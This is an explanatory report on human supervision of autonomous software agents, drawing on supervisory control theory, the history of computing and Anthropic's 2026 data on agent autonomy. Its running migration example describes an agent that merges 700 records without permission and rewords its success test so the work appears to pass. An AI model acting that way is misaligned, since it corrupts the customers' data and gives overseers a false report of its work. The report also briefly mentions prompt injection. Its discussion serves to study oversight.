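# Human supervision of autonomous software systems

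## What does it mean to supervise software instead of operating it?

Supervising autonomous software means giving a program a goal, watching how it pursues that goal, and correcting it when it goes wrong. A person operating software instead chooses each step, and the program carries out only that step. Engineers have studied supervision since the 1960s, first in remote-controlled machines and later in aircraft, power stations and missile batteries. People now also supervise software on ordinary office computers, because programs that rely on language models (systems that generate text, including computer commands) can carry out long tasks with little help.

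A tool, such as a spreadsheet or a file-copying command, is software that does only what its user tells it to do, one step at a time. An agent is software that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts on other systems to reach it. An operator performs each step with a tool, while a supervisor directs an agent, monitors it and can correct it.

Suppose a firm wants to move 200,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. An engineer who operates the tools herself would type a command to export the records, open the file, notice that the dates are in the wrong format, convert them, type the import command, read the error message and try again. With an agent, she types one request to copy the records into the new database and check that they arrived. The agent works out the exports, conversions and imports. The engineer still answers to the firm for the result, but she no longer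 sees each step unless she looks.

### How an agent works

The language model inside an agent only produces text. It cannot open a database. A layer of ordinary software around it, the harness, gives the model tools, permissions, memory and limits, and the two together make up the agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how they interact in Codex, the coding agent of the company OpenAI:

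1. The harness assembles a prompt. This is a body of text with the person's request, standing instructions, a list of tools that the model may call, and a description of what the agent has permission to do.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a message for the person or a request for a tool call, for example a command to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness runs it and adds the output to the prompt.
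4. The model processes the longer prompt and responds again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the person.

The word "tool" has its usual meaning here. A command that lists files, for example, does exactly what its caller specifies, whether the caller is a person or a model.

In the migration, the first tool call might be a query that lists the tables in the old database. The output shows a date column in an unusual format, so the model writes a script to convert the dates. The import fails, the error message goes into the prompt, and the model revises the script. Neither the engineer nor the people who built the agent wrote this sequence in advance.

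The cycle can run for a long time. Bolin notes that a model could request hundreds of tool calls between one human message and the next, and that the agent's main output is often the changes it has made to files rather than its closing message. A closing message such as "The records are in the new database" marks the end of the cycle but does not prove that the records are there. To check, the engineer must inspect the database itself or the trace, which is the record of the agent's steps, including its tool calls, their results and its stated reasoning.

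Long tasks also complicate supervision because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted and unreadable to the person. An hour into a task, the model may have only a condensed form of an instruction the engineer gave in the first minute.

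### Supervisory control

The theory that fits this arrangement is much older than language models. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, traces it to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and to a problem in spaceflight. Signals between the ground and a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours. With such a delay, a person steering a remote arm by hand has to move it a little, wait to see what happened, and move it again. Sheridan proposed that the person send goals and a computer on the spacecraft handle the movements.

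In a later chapter on robots for space, Sheridan describes a supervisor who sends the machine goals, constraints, plans and suggestions, and gets back reports of accomplishments and difficulties, with raw sensor data on request. The arrangement also proved useful where there was no delay, because a machine sometimes had to react faster than a distant person could, for instance to avoid dropping an object. The engineer with the database uses the same division of labour for a more ordinary reason: she has other work to do.

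Supervisory control means setting goals and limits for an automated system, monitoring it and occasionally adjusting it, while a computer does the moment-to-moment control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine specialists, explains the term by analogy with an office. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarise the results. How closely the manager must be involved depends on how capable the staff are.

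Sheridan and Hennessy give a strict and a broad definition of supervision. Under the strict definition, the computer must close a control loop through its own sensors and effectors, which means that it measures the effect of its action and uses the measurement to select the next one, as a thermostat does. The person sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments, and the computer responds to new information under a blanket authorisation. The broad definition also includes a computer that condenses data into a display, or expands a person's order into many detailed actions, without checking the effects as it goes.

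A migration script that runs forty fixed commands in order meets only the broad definition, while an agent that changes its next command based on the result of each import meets the strict one. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that the two may look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts through the computer either way. For example, an engineer watching a progress bar cannot tell whether the program is following her plan or revising it.

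Supervision can be simple. In the simplest case in the workshop report, a lift attendant sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reverse the automatic doors. Supervisors can also operate a system directly. Hawley and colleagues treat direct control and supervisory control as two ends of a continuum and want systems that let people use both. The engineer briefly becomes an operator when opening the new database to correct one misspelt name by hand.

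### The five functions in one migration

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Sheridan's usual word for the second is teaching.

**Planning** is deciding what the computer should do automatically and when it should stop. The engineer decides that the agent will copy the records and leave the originals alone, so the old database remains complete. The agent will begin with a sample of 1,000 records, and it may not delete anything or email customers. She also decides that the copy will count as successful if both databases hold the same number of records and fifty records picked at random match field by field.

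**Teaching** is putting the plan into the computer. This meant programming for an industrial robot, but for an agent it means writing a request and changing some settings in the harness and the database. The engineer writes out the plan and gives the agent an account that can read the old database but not change it. The database will then reject a forbidden command even if the model misinterprets the request. She also sets an approval gate, a point where the agent must get permission to continue, just before the step that switches the firm's website to the new database.

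Planning a task and teaching it to the computer tend to become one step when the computer accepts ordinary language. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on the developers' own projects. The developers wrote plans detailed enough for the agent to act on directly, and one said that "the planning itself was the teaching."

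**Monitoring** is watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments. The sample run goes well, the agent starts on the full set, and the engineer checks in every few minutes. After the first 100,000 records, she finds only 99,300 in the new database. The agent's progress note reads "counts match after removing duplicates". In the trace, she finds that the agent treated 700 records as duplicates and merged them because each shared an email address with another record. Some were duplicates, but others belonged to married couples who share an address or to shops where two buyers use the same mailbox. The plan did not forbid merging, and the agent had changed the test of success to fit what it had done.

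**Intervening** is interrupting the automatic process, either to stop it and start something else or to take over by hand. The engineer stops the agent and empties the new database. This is a rollback, which returns a system to the state it was in before an action, and it is easy here because the old records are intact. Intervening usually leads back to teaching, and here the engineer adds a rule that every customer number keeps its own record, asks for suspected duplicates in a separate file, and restarts the agent.

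**Learning** means using the experience to plan better. The engineer now knows that the agent may treat a shared email address as proof of identity, and that a test of success must be worded so that it can't be reinterpreted. When the firm moves its supplier records the following month, the engineer includes both points in the plan from the start.

These functions run at different speeds. Sheridan and Hennessy describe three loops. In the short loop, within monitoring, the supervisor checks and adjusts. The intermediate loop runs from intervening back to instructing, and the long loop runs from learning back to planning. In the migration, the short loop takes minutes, the intermediate one perhaps an hour, and the long one a month.

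The list has never been entirely fixed. In *Automation*, a short essay, Sheridan names six functions and puts diagnosing between monitoring and intervening. The migration gives some reason to prefer that version, because the engineer could see from the count that something was wrong but needed the trace, and some knowledge of the firm's customers, to find out what.

Park and colleagues go further and identify seven stages. They separate Review, in which developers check finished work, from monitoring. Manual Fix is also a separate stage, in which developers make a correction themselves because that is quicker than explaining it. Learning becomes Update Assets, in which developers write the lesson into a file that the agent receives at the start of later tasks. For Sheridan, the lesson stayed mainly in the supervisor's understanding. The largest departure is a stage called Wait. Sheridan's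 supervisor watches a process, whereas many of these developers started the agent and turned to other work. The evidence comes from sessions of about 40 minutes and from the developers' own diagrams of their habits, so it is good evidence of how experienced people arrange their supervision but a poor guide to how many errors they catch.

### Levels and stages of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) gave the field's best-known answer to how much of a task the computer should do. They proposed a scale of ten levels. In the later version that Hawley and colleagues reprint, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto the action before it happens, and at level 7 the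 computer acts first and then informs the operator. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the operator.

The scale describes degrees of automation between manual and automatic, correcting the common belief that there are none. But a single level can't describe a system that behaves differently from step to step. The migration agent works at level 7 when it copies each batch and then reports it, but at level 5 when it waits for approval before switching the website.

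Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with part of this problem when they separated four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For the 700 merged records, the two extremes at each stage look like this:

| Stage | The engineer does it | The agent does it |
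|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | She opens both databases and counts the records | It queries both databases and collects the counts |
| Analysing it | She searches for records that look alike | It lists 700 records that share an email address with another |
| Deciding | She chooses which records to merge | It selects all 700 for merging |
| Acting | She runs the merge | It runs the merge |

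The migration error occurred at the third stage. The engineer could have left the other three stages to the agent, kept only the merge decision for herself, and lost very little time.

Sheridan was uneasy about the fame of the ten levels. In an essay at STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes him as saying they were "taken more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman objects that a one-dimensional scale describes only cases where more automation means less human control, and that even the four stages imply that full automation is the goal. His criticism fits the levels better than the stages, because Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a way to decide how far to automate each function, and their first criterion was the effect on human performance. Whether the level of automation predicts how well people perform is an empirical question.

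### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases are now often used where the ten levels once were. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person before it acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Both phrases were used in the debate over weapons before most people applied them to office software. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes an in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and use force only on a human command, and an on-the-loop weapon as one that does both under an operator who can override it. Patriot missile batteries had a human on the loop in both Gulf wars, when they engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while their operators monitored. Hawley and colleagues count those engagements as successes, but add that Patriot also fired on friendly forces unacceptably often because of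 misclassified tracks.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that being in the loop and being on the loop differ in kind, not just degree. A person in the loop is part of the mechanism, which produces no output without their contribution. A person on the loop stands outside a process that would run anyway, and can prevent, change or override its result. A practical way to tell them apart is therefore to check what happens if the person does nothing. An agent at an approval gate stops, while one supervised by a person on the loop continues. Level 5 of the old scale therefore puts a person in the loop, and level 6, where the operator has a short time to object, puts a person on it.

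A person on the loop does not have to watch the system while it works. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) examines a setting in which tutors periodically review records of conversations between students and an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. The correction comes after the student has received the answer, which is tolerable in a tutorial but would be much less so if the system had deleted something.

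Baum and Laux conclude that human oversight proper is a form of being on the loop, because a person who is part of the process is not overseeing it from outside. Most writers, and some legal definitions, use the term more loosely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three models of human oversight: approving each decision in the loop, watching on the loop, and setting objectives and reviewing overall performance from over the loop. It identifies a drawback in each. Approval gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when requests come quickly. Watching depends on attention that fades. Review from over the loop copes with large volumes but finds harm to individuals late.

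Agents make the first two harder. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves each reply, she loses the time the agent was supposed to save, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she will miss the one message that reveals a colleague's unpublished results. They conclude that most supervision has to shift to planning and teaching before the agent starts and learning after it finishes, with conditions set in advance for when it must stop and ask.

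The prompt that Bolin describes includes instructions about when Codex must ask permission to run a command, and a patient person could in principle approve hundreds of commands in a row. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore goes too far when it calls approval of every action impossible by construction when an agent works through a long task. The difficulty is that approval takes time and attention, and the amount varies from step to step. The engineer gains little by approving each query that only counts records, because a mistaken count changes nothing in either database. Approving the switch of the website matters more, because new orders then go into the new database and the old one is no longer a complete copy to fall back on.

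## How did computing develop from hardware to language models and agents?

Computing developed in layers, each of which took over steps that people had previously done by hand. When the engineer in the migration types an import command herself, she does not choose which memory addresses will hold the records or where on the disk they will go. Other programs do that, and she has little reason to watch them, because she can rely on their results. An agent also takes over steps, and how closely someone has to watch it depends largely on what guarantees there are about its results.

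### From cables to compilers

The programmers of ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, set it up for each new problem by plugging in cables and setting switches. A few years later, machines that stored their programs in memory made this rewiring unnecessary. A programmer now wrote a list of numbers, some standing for operations such as addition and others for places in memory. When the machine worked, it carried out exactly those operations, whether or not they made sense, but it often broke down. Edsger Dijkstra, who started programming in Amsterdam in 1952, marvelled in his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, that the first machines had worked at all.

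An assembler is a program that turns short words into those numbers. The programmer could write ADD and a name such as TOTAL, and no longer had to look up operation codes or recount memory locations after every change. Each line still became one known machine instruction, so the programmer had less clerical work without losing any control. Subroutines, ready-made sequences for common jobs such as finding a square root, went a little further, because the programmer named the job and relied on steps that somebody else had written. Dijkstra noted that EDSAC, an early computer in Cambridge, had a library of subroutines from the beginning, and he ranked the subroutine among the greatest inventions in software.

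A compiler translates text in a programming language into machine instructions, often many for a single line. IBM released its first FORTRAN compiler in 1957. Scientists could then write something close to a formula and leave the choice of instructions to the compiler, which was supposed to produce machine code that did what the text meant.

That promise depends on how well the text's meaning is defined, and FORTRAN at first had no definition separate from its compiler. Dijkstra complained in 1972 that FORTRAN users still understood the language through the implementation they used, and still read raw memory dumps. He credited the report on ALGOL 60 with the next step. ALGOL 60's designers tried to define the language independently of any machine or compiler. A programmer can use such a definition to show that a compiler is wrong.

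High-level languages also caught mistakes. Machine code has almost no redundancy, so one wrong digit usually produces another valid program, which gives a wrong answer. In a note from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra called it a significant improvement that many silly mistakes now produced an error message instead. He added that some programmers found the error messages more annoying than the wrong answers.

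### Operating systems, screens and unattended services

People called the first operating systems monitors or supervisors. The Atlas computer at the University of Manchester ran a program named the Supervisor in the early 1960s. Before such programs, a machine-room operator loaded each job from cards or tape, waited for it to finish and loaded the next. The monitor took over the loading, and users submitted their jobs with a few lines of instructions about what to run. Later systems shared one machine among many programs and, with help from the hardware, prevented each program from overwriting the others' memory. This guarantee differs from the compiler's, because a program under an operating system may be full of errors and the system only limits what those errors can damage.

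Dijkstra described how, at about the same time, devices such as printers and card readers began to interrupt the processor at unpredictable and irreproducible moments, whereas the older machine had at least seemed fully deterministic. Programmers have had to cope with some unpredictability ever since.

Graphical applications spread in the 1980s and spared users from memorising commands. Shneiderman, the critic of Sheridan's ten levels, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for programs in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. This layer guarantees those properties. Unlike with the other layers, users delegate very little to it, since someone who drags a file into a folder has both chosen the step and performed it.

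With networked services, administrators no longer started each run or sat through it. A mail server runs day and night, handling messages for people its administrator never meets. The administrator writes a configuration that sets who may connect, how much memory the service may use, and what should trigger an alarm. Guarantees at this layer are usually rates. A provider that promises 99.9 per cent availability allows itself about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month, but cannot predict when those minutes will occur. Administrators of such services were already supervising in the broad sense of Sheridan and Hennessy, although the service followed a fixed program.

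### The dispute over software agents in the 1990s

Soon after graphical programs became dominant, some researchers began to doubt that they would be enough. Shneiderman debated this with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences in early 1997, and a magazine printed excerpts as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

Maes used the term "software agent" for a program that has information about a user's habits and interests, acts without being told to, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as those interests change. She argued that overloaded people have to delegate, and that they would delegate to software as they did to assistants. Twenty years earlier, everything on a computer was where its user had put it. By the time she wrote, the web changed constantly, nobody had organised it, and most new users had no training.

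Most of her examples only made suggestions. Letizia, for instance, read ahead through the links on a web page and pointed out those that matched the user's interests. Kasbah's agents, however, bargained for the user with other people or their agents. A student selling a second-hand CD could tell an agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, take up to two months and lower the price only towards the end. Sheridan had proposed instructing a remote arm in much the same way, with a goal and limits.

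Shneiderman wanted to put thousands of items on the screen in an orderly way and let people look. His group had plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and by the number of days until a decision on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and far more cases exceeded that limit than the officials expected. The plot also showed some odd lines, which the researchers took for a bug. The lines turned out to be groups of youths from one county, all brought in on drug charges on the same day. Shneiderman found it hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate a pattern like that.

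Shneiderman's larger worry was responsibility. He argued that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged people to treat the computer as the responsible party, when either programmers or operators cause its failures. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents but did not see why the problem was specific to agents. A mishap at the second debate complicated Shneiderman's claim that the fault lies with either programmers or operators. A colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which focused on the poster behind the speakers, and nearly all the pictures were useless. Shneiderman blamed himself for giving no instructions, the colleague as the user, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

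By the end, the two agreed on a good deal. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and said that users must understand what an agent does and be able to take back control. Shneiderman replied that he might have written her closing slide. Their remaining differences came partly from the problems they chose. Maes said that she worked on tasks where an error does little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. When asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman pointed to Sheridan's work and warned that operators who cannot predict an automatic system will switch it off.

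Agents now edit production databases, so the condition on which Maes defended delegation often no longer holds. Shneiderman's demand holds up better. He wanted the promoters of agents to show users enough to "monitor and supervise the performance of agents", and he complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the topic. But he wrongly took the disappearance of a few commercial products as evidence that natural-language interaction had failed.

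In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, the design researcher Donald Norman (1997) set out the same concerns almost as a specification. He thought the main difficulties would be social, and that users would accept agents if they could find out what an agent had done for them, if private matters stayed private, if the agent took no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission, and if they could trace the sequence of its actions and undo any of them. Norman wrote, "We don't yet know how to do this." Most of these conditions correspond to the trace, the approval gate and the rollback of the migration.

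Norman also distinguished between actual control, which engineers must ensure, and the feeling of control, which users must have. He expected people to want a report of every action at first and to find full reports annoying once they trusted the agent, though they would still want the full record to exist, as they do with bank statements. Users can evidently feel in control when they are not, since someone who has stopped reading the reports feels the same whether or not the agent has begun to make mistakes.

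### Trained networks, language models and agents

The best-known account of the newer layers comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk to students and company founders, Karpathy (2025) said that software had barely changed at a fundamental level for 70 years and had then changed about twice in quick succession. He calls code that people write Software 1.0, the weights of a neural network Software 2.0, and prompts to a language model Software 3.0. Weights are the numbers that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output.

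In *Verifiability*, Karpathy explains that people specify an objective, such as accuracy in sorting images, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts a neural network's weights a little at a time to improve its performance on that objective. People supply examples and a score instead of writing the rules or the weights themselves. The guarantee at this layer is a measurement of how well the network performs. A network that correctly labels 980 of 1,000 photographs it was not trained on will probably do about as well on similar ones, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones it will get wrong. At Tesla, Karpathy saw networks replace hand-written code for tasks such as combining the images from a car's several cameras, and the team deleted that code.

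Each of those networks had one fixed function, whereas a language model can take on a new task from a description. Karpathy gives the example of deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. A programmer can write rules for this, train a network on labelled texts, or ask a language model in English and show it a few cases. Using a language model saves the programmer from collecting labelled texts and training a network, but it also leaves the accuracy unmeasured unless someone sets up a test. The model's success on other tasks is a poor substitute for a test because its ability varies from task to task, which Karpathy calls jagged intelligence.

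Adding a harness to the model makes it an agent, and the person no longer chooses the steps. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) dates this change in his own work to December 2025, when he noticed that he could not remember the last time he had corrected an agent's code. The summary, which a language model wrote from a recorded conversation and Karpathy checked, describes programmers handing over "macro actions" to agents, such as building a feature or reworking part of a system.

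His example of the new style is an installer. A conventional installation script needs a branch for every kind of computer it may run on, so it grows long and brittle. The makers of OpenClaw, an agent program, instead published a block of text for users to paste into an agent they already had. That agent inspects the computer, installs OpenClaw and handles errors as they occur. The summary describes this kind of program as "less precise, but more adaptive".

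Karpathy also gives an example of the lost precision. He had an agent build a web application in which people logged in with a Google account and paid through Stripe. The agent matched payments to accounts by email address, although a customer may use different addresses for Google and Stripe. The imaginary migration agent made almost the same mistake when it took a shared email address as proof of identity.

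Karpathy says that the newer kinds of software are "eating" the older, but he advises programmers to be fluent in all three because each has its advantages. In *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, an annotated guide to the talk, Wang (2025) objects that Karpathy's version focuses too much on prompts, and prefers to define Software 3.0 as ordinary code and neural networks combined. Wang's definition seems better for agents, because the limits on what an agent can do are in the ordinary code of the harness.

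### The language model as an operating system

In the same talk Karpathy compares a language model to an operating system, or to a new computer that has its own operating system. The model corresponds to the processor and the context window to the memory, and the model coordinates both to solve problems. An application such as Cursor, a code editor, can run on models from several companies, just as other applications can run on Windows, Mac or Linux. Language models remind him of computing in the 1960s because computation is expensive, so the models run on central machines that many people share over a network. He also compares typing to a chatbot to typing at a terminal before anyone had invented a general graphical interface.

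The comparison to an operating system describes the industry well, but it misses what operating systems are for, which is keeping programs apart and enforcing permissions regardless of what the programs contain. A context window has no such partition. The engineer's instructions, the contents of a customer record and an error message all enter the model as text in one sequence, so a sentence in a customer record that looks like an instruction may affect the next step. Karpathy acknowledges this weakness when he calls the models gullible and open to prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model will read.

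The harness, along with the real operating system underneath, is therefore the part of an agent that most closely resembles an operating system. When the migration engineer gave the agent an account that could not change the old database, she relied on a guarantee dating from the 1960s that an error can't spread past a fixed boundary.

### Is an agent the next layer of abstraction?

In computing, an abstraction describes what a machine does and leaves out how it does it. Many programmers see agents as the next step in a series of abstractions. People stopped writing machine code when compilers came, and these programmers expect people to stop writing programs now. The comparison is right about the work people stop doing, but agents may not offer the same guarantees as earlier abstractions. Dijkstra held that the purpose of abstraction is to create "a new semantic level in which one can be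 absolutely precise". Amir Yazdanbakhsh, a researcher at Google DeepMind, quotes this remark on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, and asks which guarantees are left when the layers themselves are probabilistic.

One line from the migration shows the difference. The old database stores dates as text, for example 03/04/2021, and a conversion program has to split the text into three numbers and put each in its place. Part of the program might read:

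`day = parts[0]`

In many languages, lists start at position zero, so the line stores the first number under the name `day`. The language definition requires `day` to behave as if it were 3. A compiler may keep the value in one part of the processor or another, move the operation earlier or later, or remove the name altogether, so two compilers will produce different machine code. However, compilers contain bugs, and some languages leave the result undefined if the list is empty. The definition also doesn't guarantee that 3 really is the day. If an American office typed the dates with the month first, the program will get this one wrong in the same way on every run.

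Now the engineer asks an agent to "convert the dates to the standard format". It may write the line above. On another run it may write `month = parts[0]`, which turns 3 April into 4 March. Both versions compile, process this record without an error, and are consistent with the request, which doesn't specify the order of the numbers. Unlike the fixed line, the agent can also search the column, find 25/04/2021, and conclude that the first number must be the day. The engineer might well be grateful for that, but her request doesn't ensure that the agent will do it.

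Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software development, says he could compile a FORTRAN function a hundred times and find exactly the same bugs, but he cannot store a prompt and expect the same behaviour each time. In the same passage, reproduced in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, he quotes a colleague's remark that programmers are "moving sideways into non-determinism" as well as up to higher levels of abstraction.

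Unrepeatable output is probably the smaller part of the problem. A supplier could fix a model's random choices so that the same prompt always produced the same program. But the prompt would still have no defined meaning, and changing "convert" to "put" might still swap the day and the month. A new version of a compiler may also generate quite different machine code from the same source code, but programmers accept this because the program's meaning stays the same.

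Defenders of the "next layer" view reply that FORTRAN programmers also lacked an independent definition of their language at first, and checked the machine's memory much as developers now check generated code. Agents may be at the stage FORTRAN had reached in 1957. But a FORTRAN program was already a formal text, so people could write the definition later. English is harder to define this way, because a version with one fixed meaning for every sentence would no longer be the English that people find easy.

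### Dijkstra's objection

Dijkstra foresaw something like this dispute. Programmers had always resented machines that carried out obviously mistaken instructions, and some hoped for a more sensible machine that would accept instructions in their own language and take over some of their work. Dijkstra argued that a change of interface can increase the work on both sides, because communicating across an interface is itself work and the total is not fixed.

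He also thought people misunderstood the value of formal notation, which is that a formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude nonsense that is nearly impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He argued that Greek mathematics stalled because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that modern science had to wait for the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. People find their own language natural, in his view, because it lets them easily make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He guessed that if computers had accepted only natural language from the start, computer scientists would have spent their time working back from it to a formal system.

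Dijkstra suspected, in closing, that machines programmed in natural language would be as hard to build as to use. *The Humble Programmer* had boldly suggested that software virtually free of bugs might arrive before the end of the 1970s, at a few per cent of the cost. He was half wrong about natural language, since the machines exist and people without any training use them. His guess about the route back to formality has held up rather well. When the engineer asks for her dates in English, the agent writes a program in a formal language, which a compiler or interpreter then processes under the old rules. No such rules govern the step from her sentence to the program, so 3 April can turn into 4 March at that step.

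### Tests, types and proofs

The usual reply is that this step needs no guarantee if its result has one. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, points out that computer engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and that hardware and software already contain much that is not deterministic. He recommends detailed specifications, tests and feedback loops, some of which include a person. Fowler, in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, observes that other engineers also live with variation. Structural engineers build in tolerances for what they cannot measure, and software engineers were unusual in having deterministic machines.

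The precedent is valid, but it depends on having something exact to check against. When a network loses part of a message, the receiving computer can tell from the numbering that a piece is missing and request it again. The engineer's request for converted dates includes no such check, so someone has to supply one, and the common kinds differ in how much they cover.

A type restricts the values that a program may store under a name. If the engineer requires months to lie between 1 and 12, a program that reads the month first will stop with an error at 25/04/2021. It will still read 03/04/2021 as 4 March without an error, even if the date was meant as 3 April.

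A test runs the program on a case with a known answer. The engineer could pick twenty customers whose dates she can confirm from signed contracts and check those dates against the new database. This works equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the program, and it would very likely expose a swapped day and month. It would miss an odd format that occurs only in other customers' records.

With a machine-checked proof, a computer verifies each step of an argument that a program satisfies a written statement for every possible input. However, the statement may be incomplete. Suppose it requires only that converting a date and then converting it back always returns the original text. A program that reads the month first can satisfy that for every date it accepts, because the second conversion undoes the first. The proof would be correct even though the program gets the customer's date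 wrong. To exclude this error, the statement must specify that the first number is the day, which the English request left out.

So the precision that Dijkstra wanted has moved from the program to the test or the specification, and a person still has to provide it or at least recognise when it is right. This can save a lot of work. One sentence about the order of the numbers is much shorter than a conversion program, and an agent can draft that sentence for the engineer to confirm. But it saves no work when describing the correct result in full is as hard as producing it.

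Copying an existing system is comparatively easy because developers can check the copy against the original. In *Fragments*, his notes from a developers' meeting in May, Fowler (2026) mentions a group that copied the GNU Cobol compiler in three days, producing 70,000 lines of Rust code that imitated the original's behaviour. The notes also stress the value of good regression tests, which check that a program still behaves as it did before. Compilers are among the most exacting kinds of software, so the example supports the reply. The migration has the same advantage as long as the old database is intact.

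New work has no known correct answer to compare it with, so checking it takes the most effort. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* raises the possibility that verification will prove harder than training the models. Checking already slows developers down. Fowler's *Fragments* for July 2026 lists the main findings of a retreat on the future of software, which the consultancy Thoughtworks reported on. The first is that verification has replaced writing code as the bottleneck.

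All these checks also require a program that someone can examine before it affects a live system. The engineer can run a conversion script on a copy of the database, compare the results and throw the copy away. But many of an agent's steps are single actions on live systems, such as sending a message or changing a setting. The engineer can check the results of these actions only after they take effect, when a customer may already have read the email.

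## How far have people moved from operating software to supervising it?

If people have moved from operating software to supervising it, records of their work should show four changes. Agents should run longer between human messages. People should approve fewer individual steps but still step in when something goes wrong, because someone who does neither is not supervising. People should also spend more of their working day directing and checking agents. Finally, these changes should appear in ordinary workplaces as well as at the companies that build agents. There is fairly good evidence that programmers let agents run longer and approve fewer steps, and one company has measured how much of its staff's AI use is spent managing agents, but evidence from ordinary workplaces is limited.

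Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a coding agent similar to Codex. In 2026 it studied how customers used its agents, then how its own staff worked, then how 58 businesses were adapting. Anthropic can see activity inside its products that outsiders cannot, but it also gains when people believe that agents are powerful, as Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) pointed out about an earlier Anthropic report.

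### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, used whole Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. In the Claude Code sessions, the researchers could time each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

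The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Agents did work alone for most of an hour, then, but very rarely. The median still understates how much they worked alone, because one 45-minute turn lasts as long as sixty 45-second turns.

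The rise was smooth, even when Anthropic released new models. The researchers concluded that better models could not be the only cause, and that users were probably also learning to trust the agent and giving it bigger jobs. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. This may be because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because many people were returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Four months of growth followed by a partial reversal is a weak basis for a forecast.

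When these figures were collected, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, but users could switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

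Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt the agent, but once they let it run, they have to stop it when it goes wrong. In older terminology, they have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop."

That is plausible, but the data do not quite establish it. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out 152 days later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to trust an agent from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions however closely they watch. But even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

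People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to carry on alone. These figures don't measure how many mistakes passed without an interruption.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments and that some of its questions may be unnecessary.

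To study agents built by other companies, the researchers had Claude check each tool call for signs of human involvement. It found them in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Across all tasks, 73% of calls appeared to have a person in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. When the researchers checked by hand, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of calls with human involvement are probably lower. But the figures may also miss reviews that companies do later, where Anthropic cannot see them.

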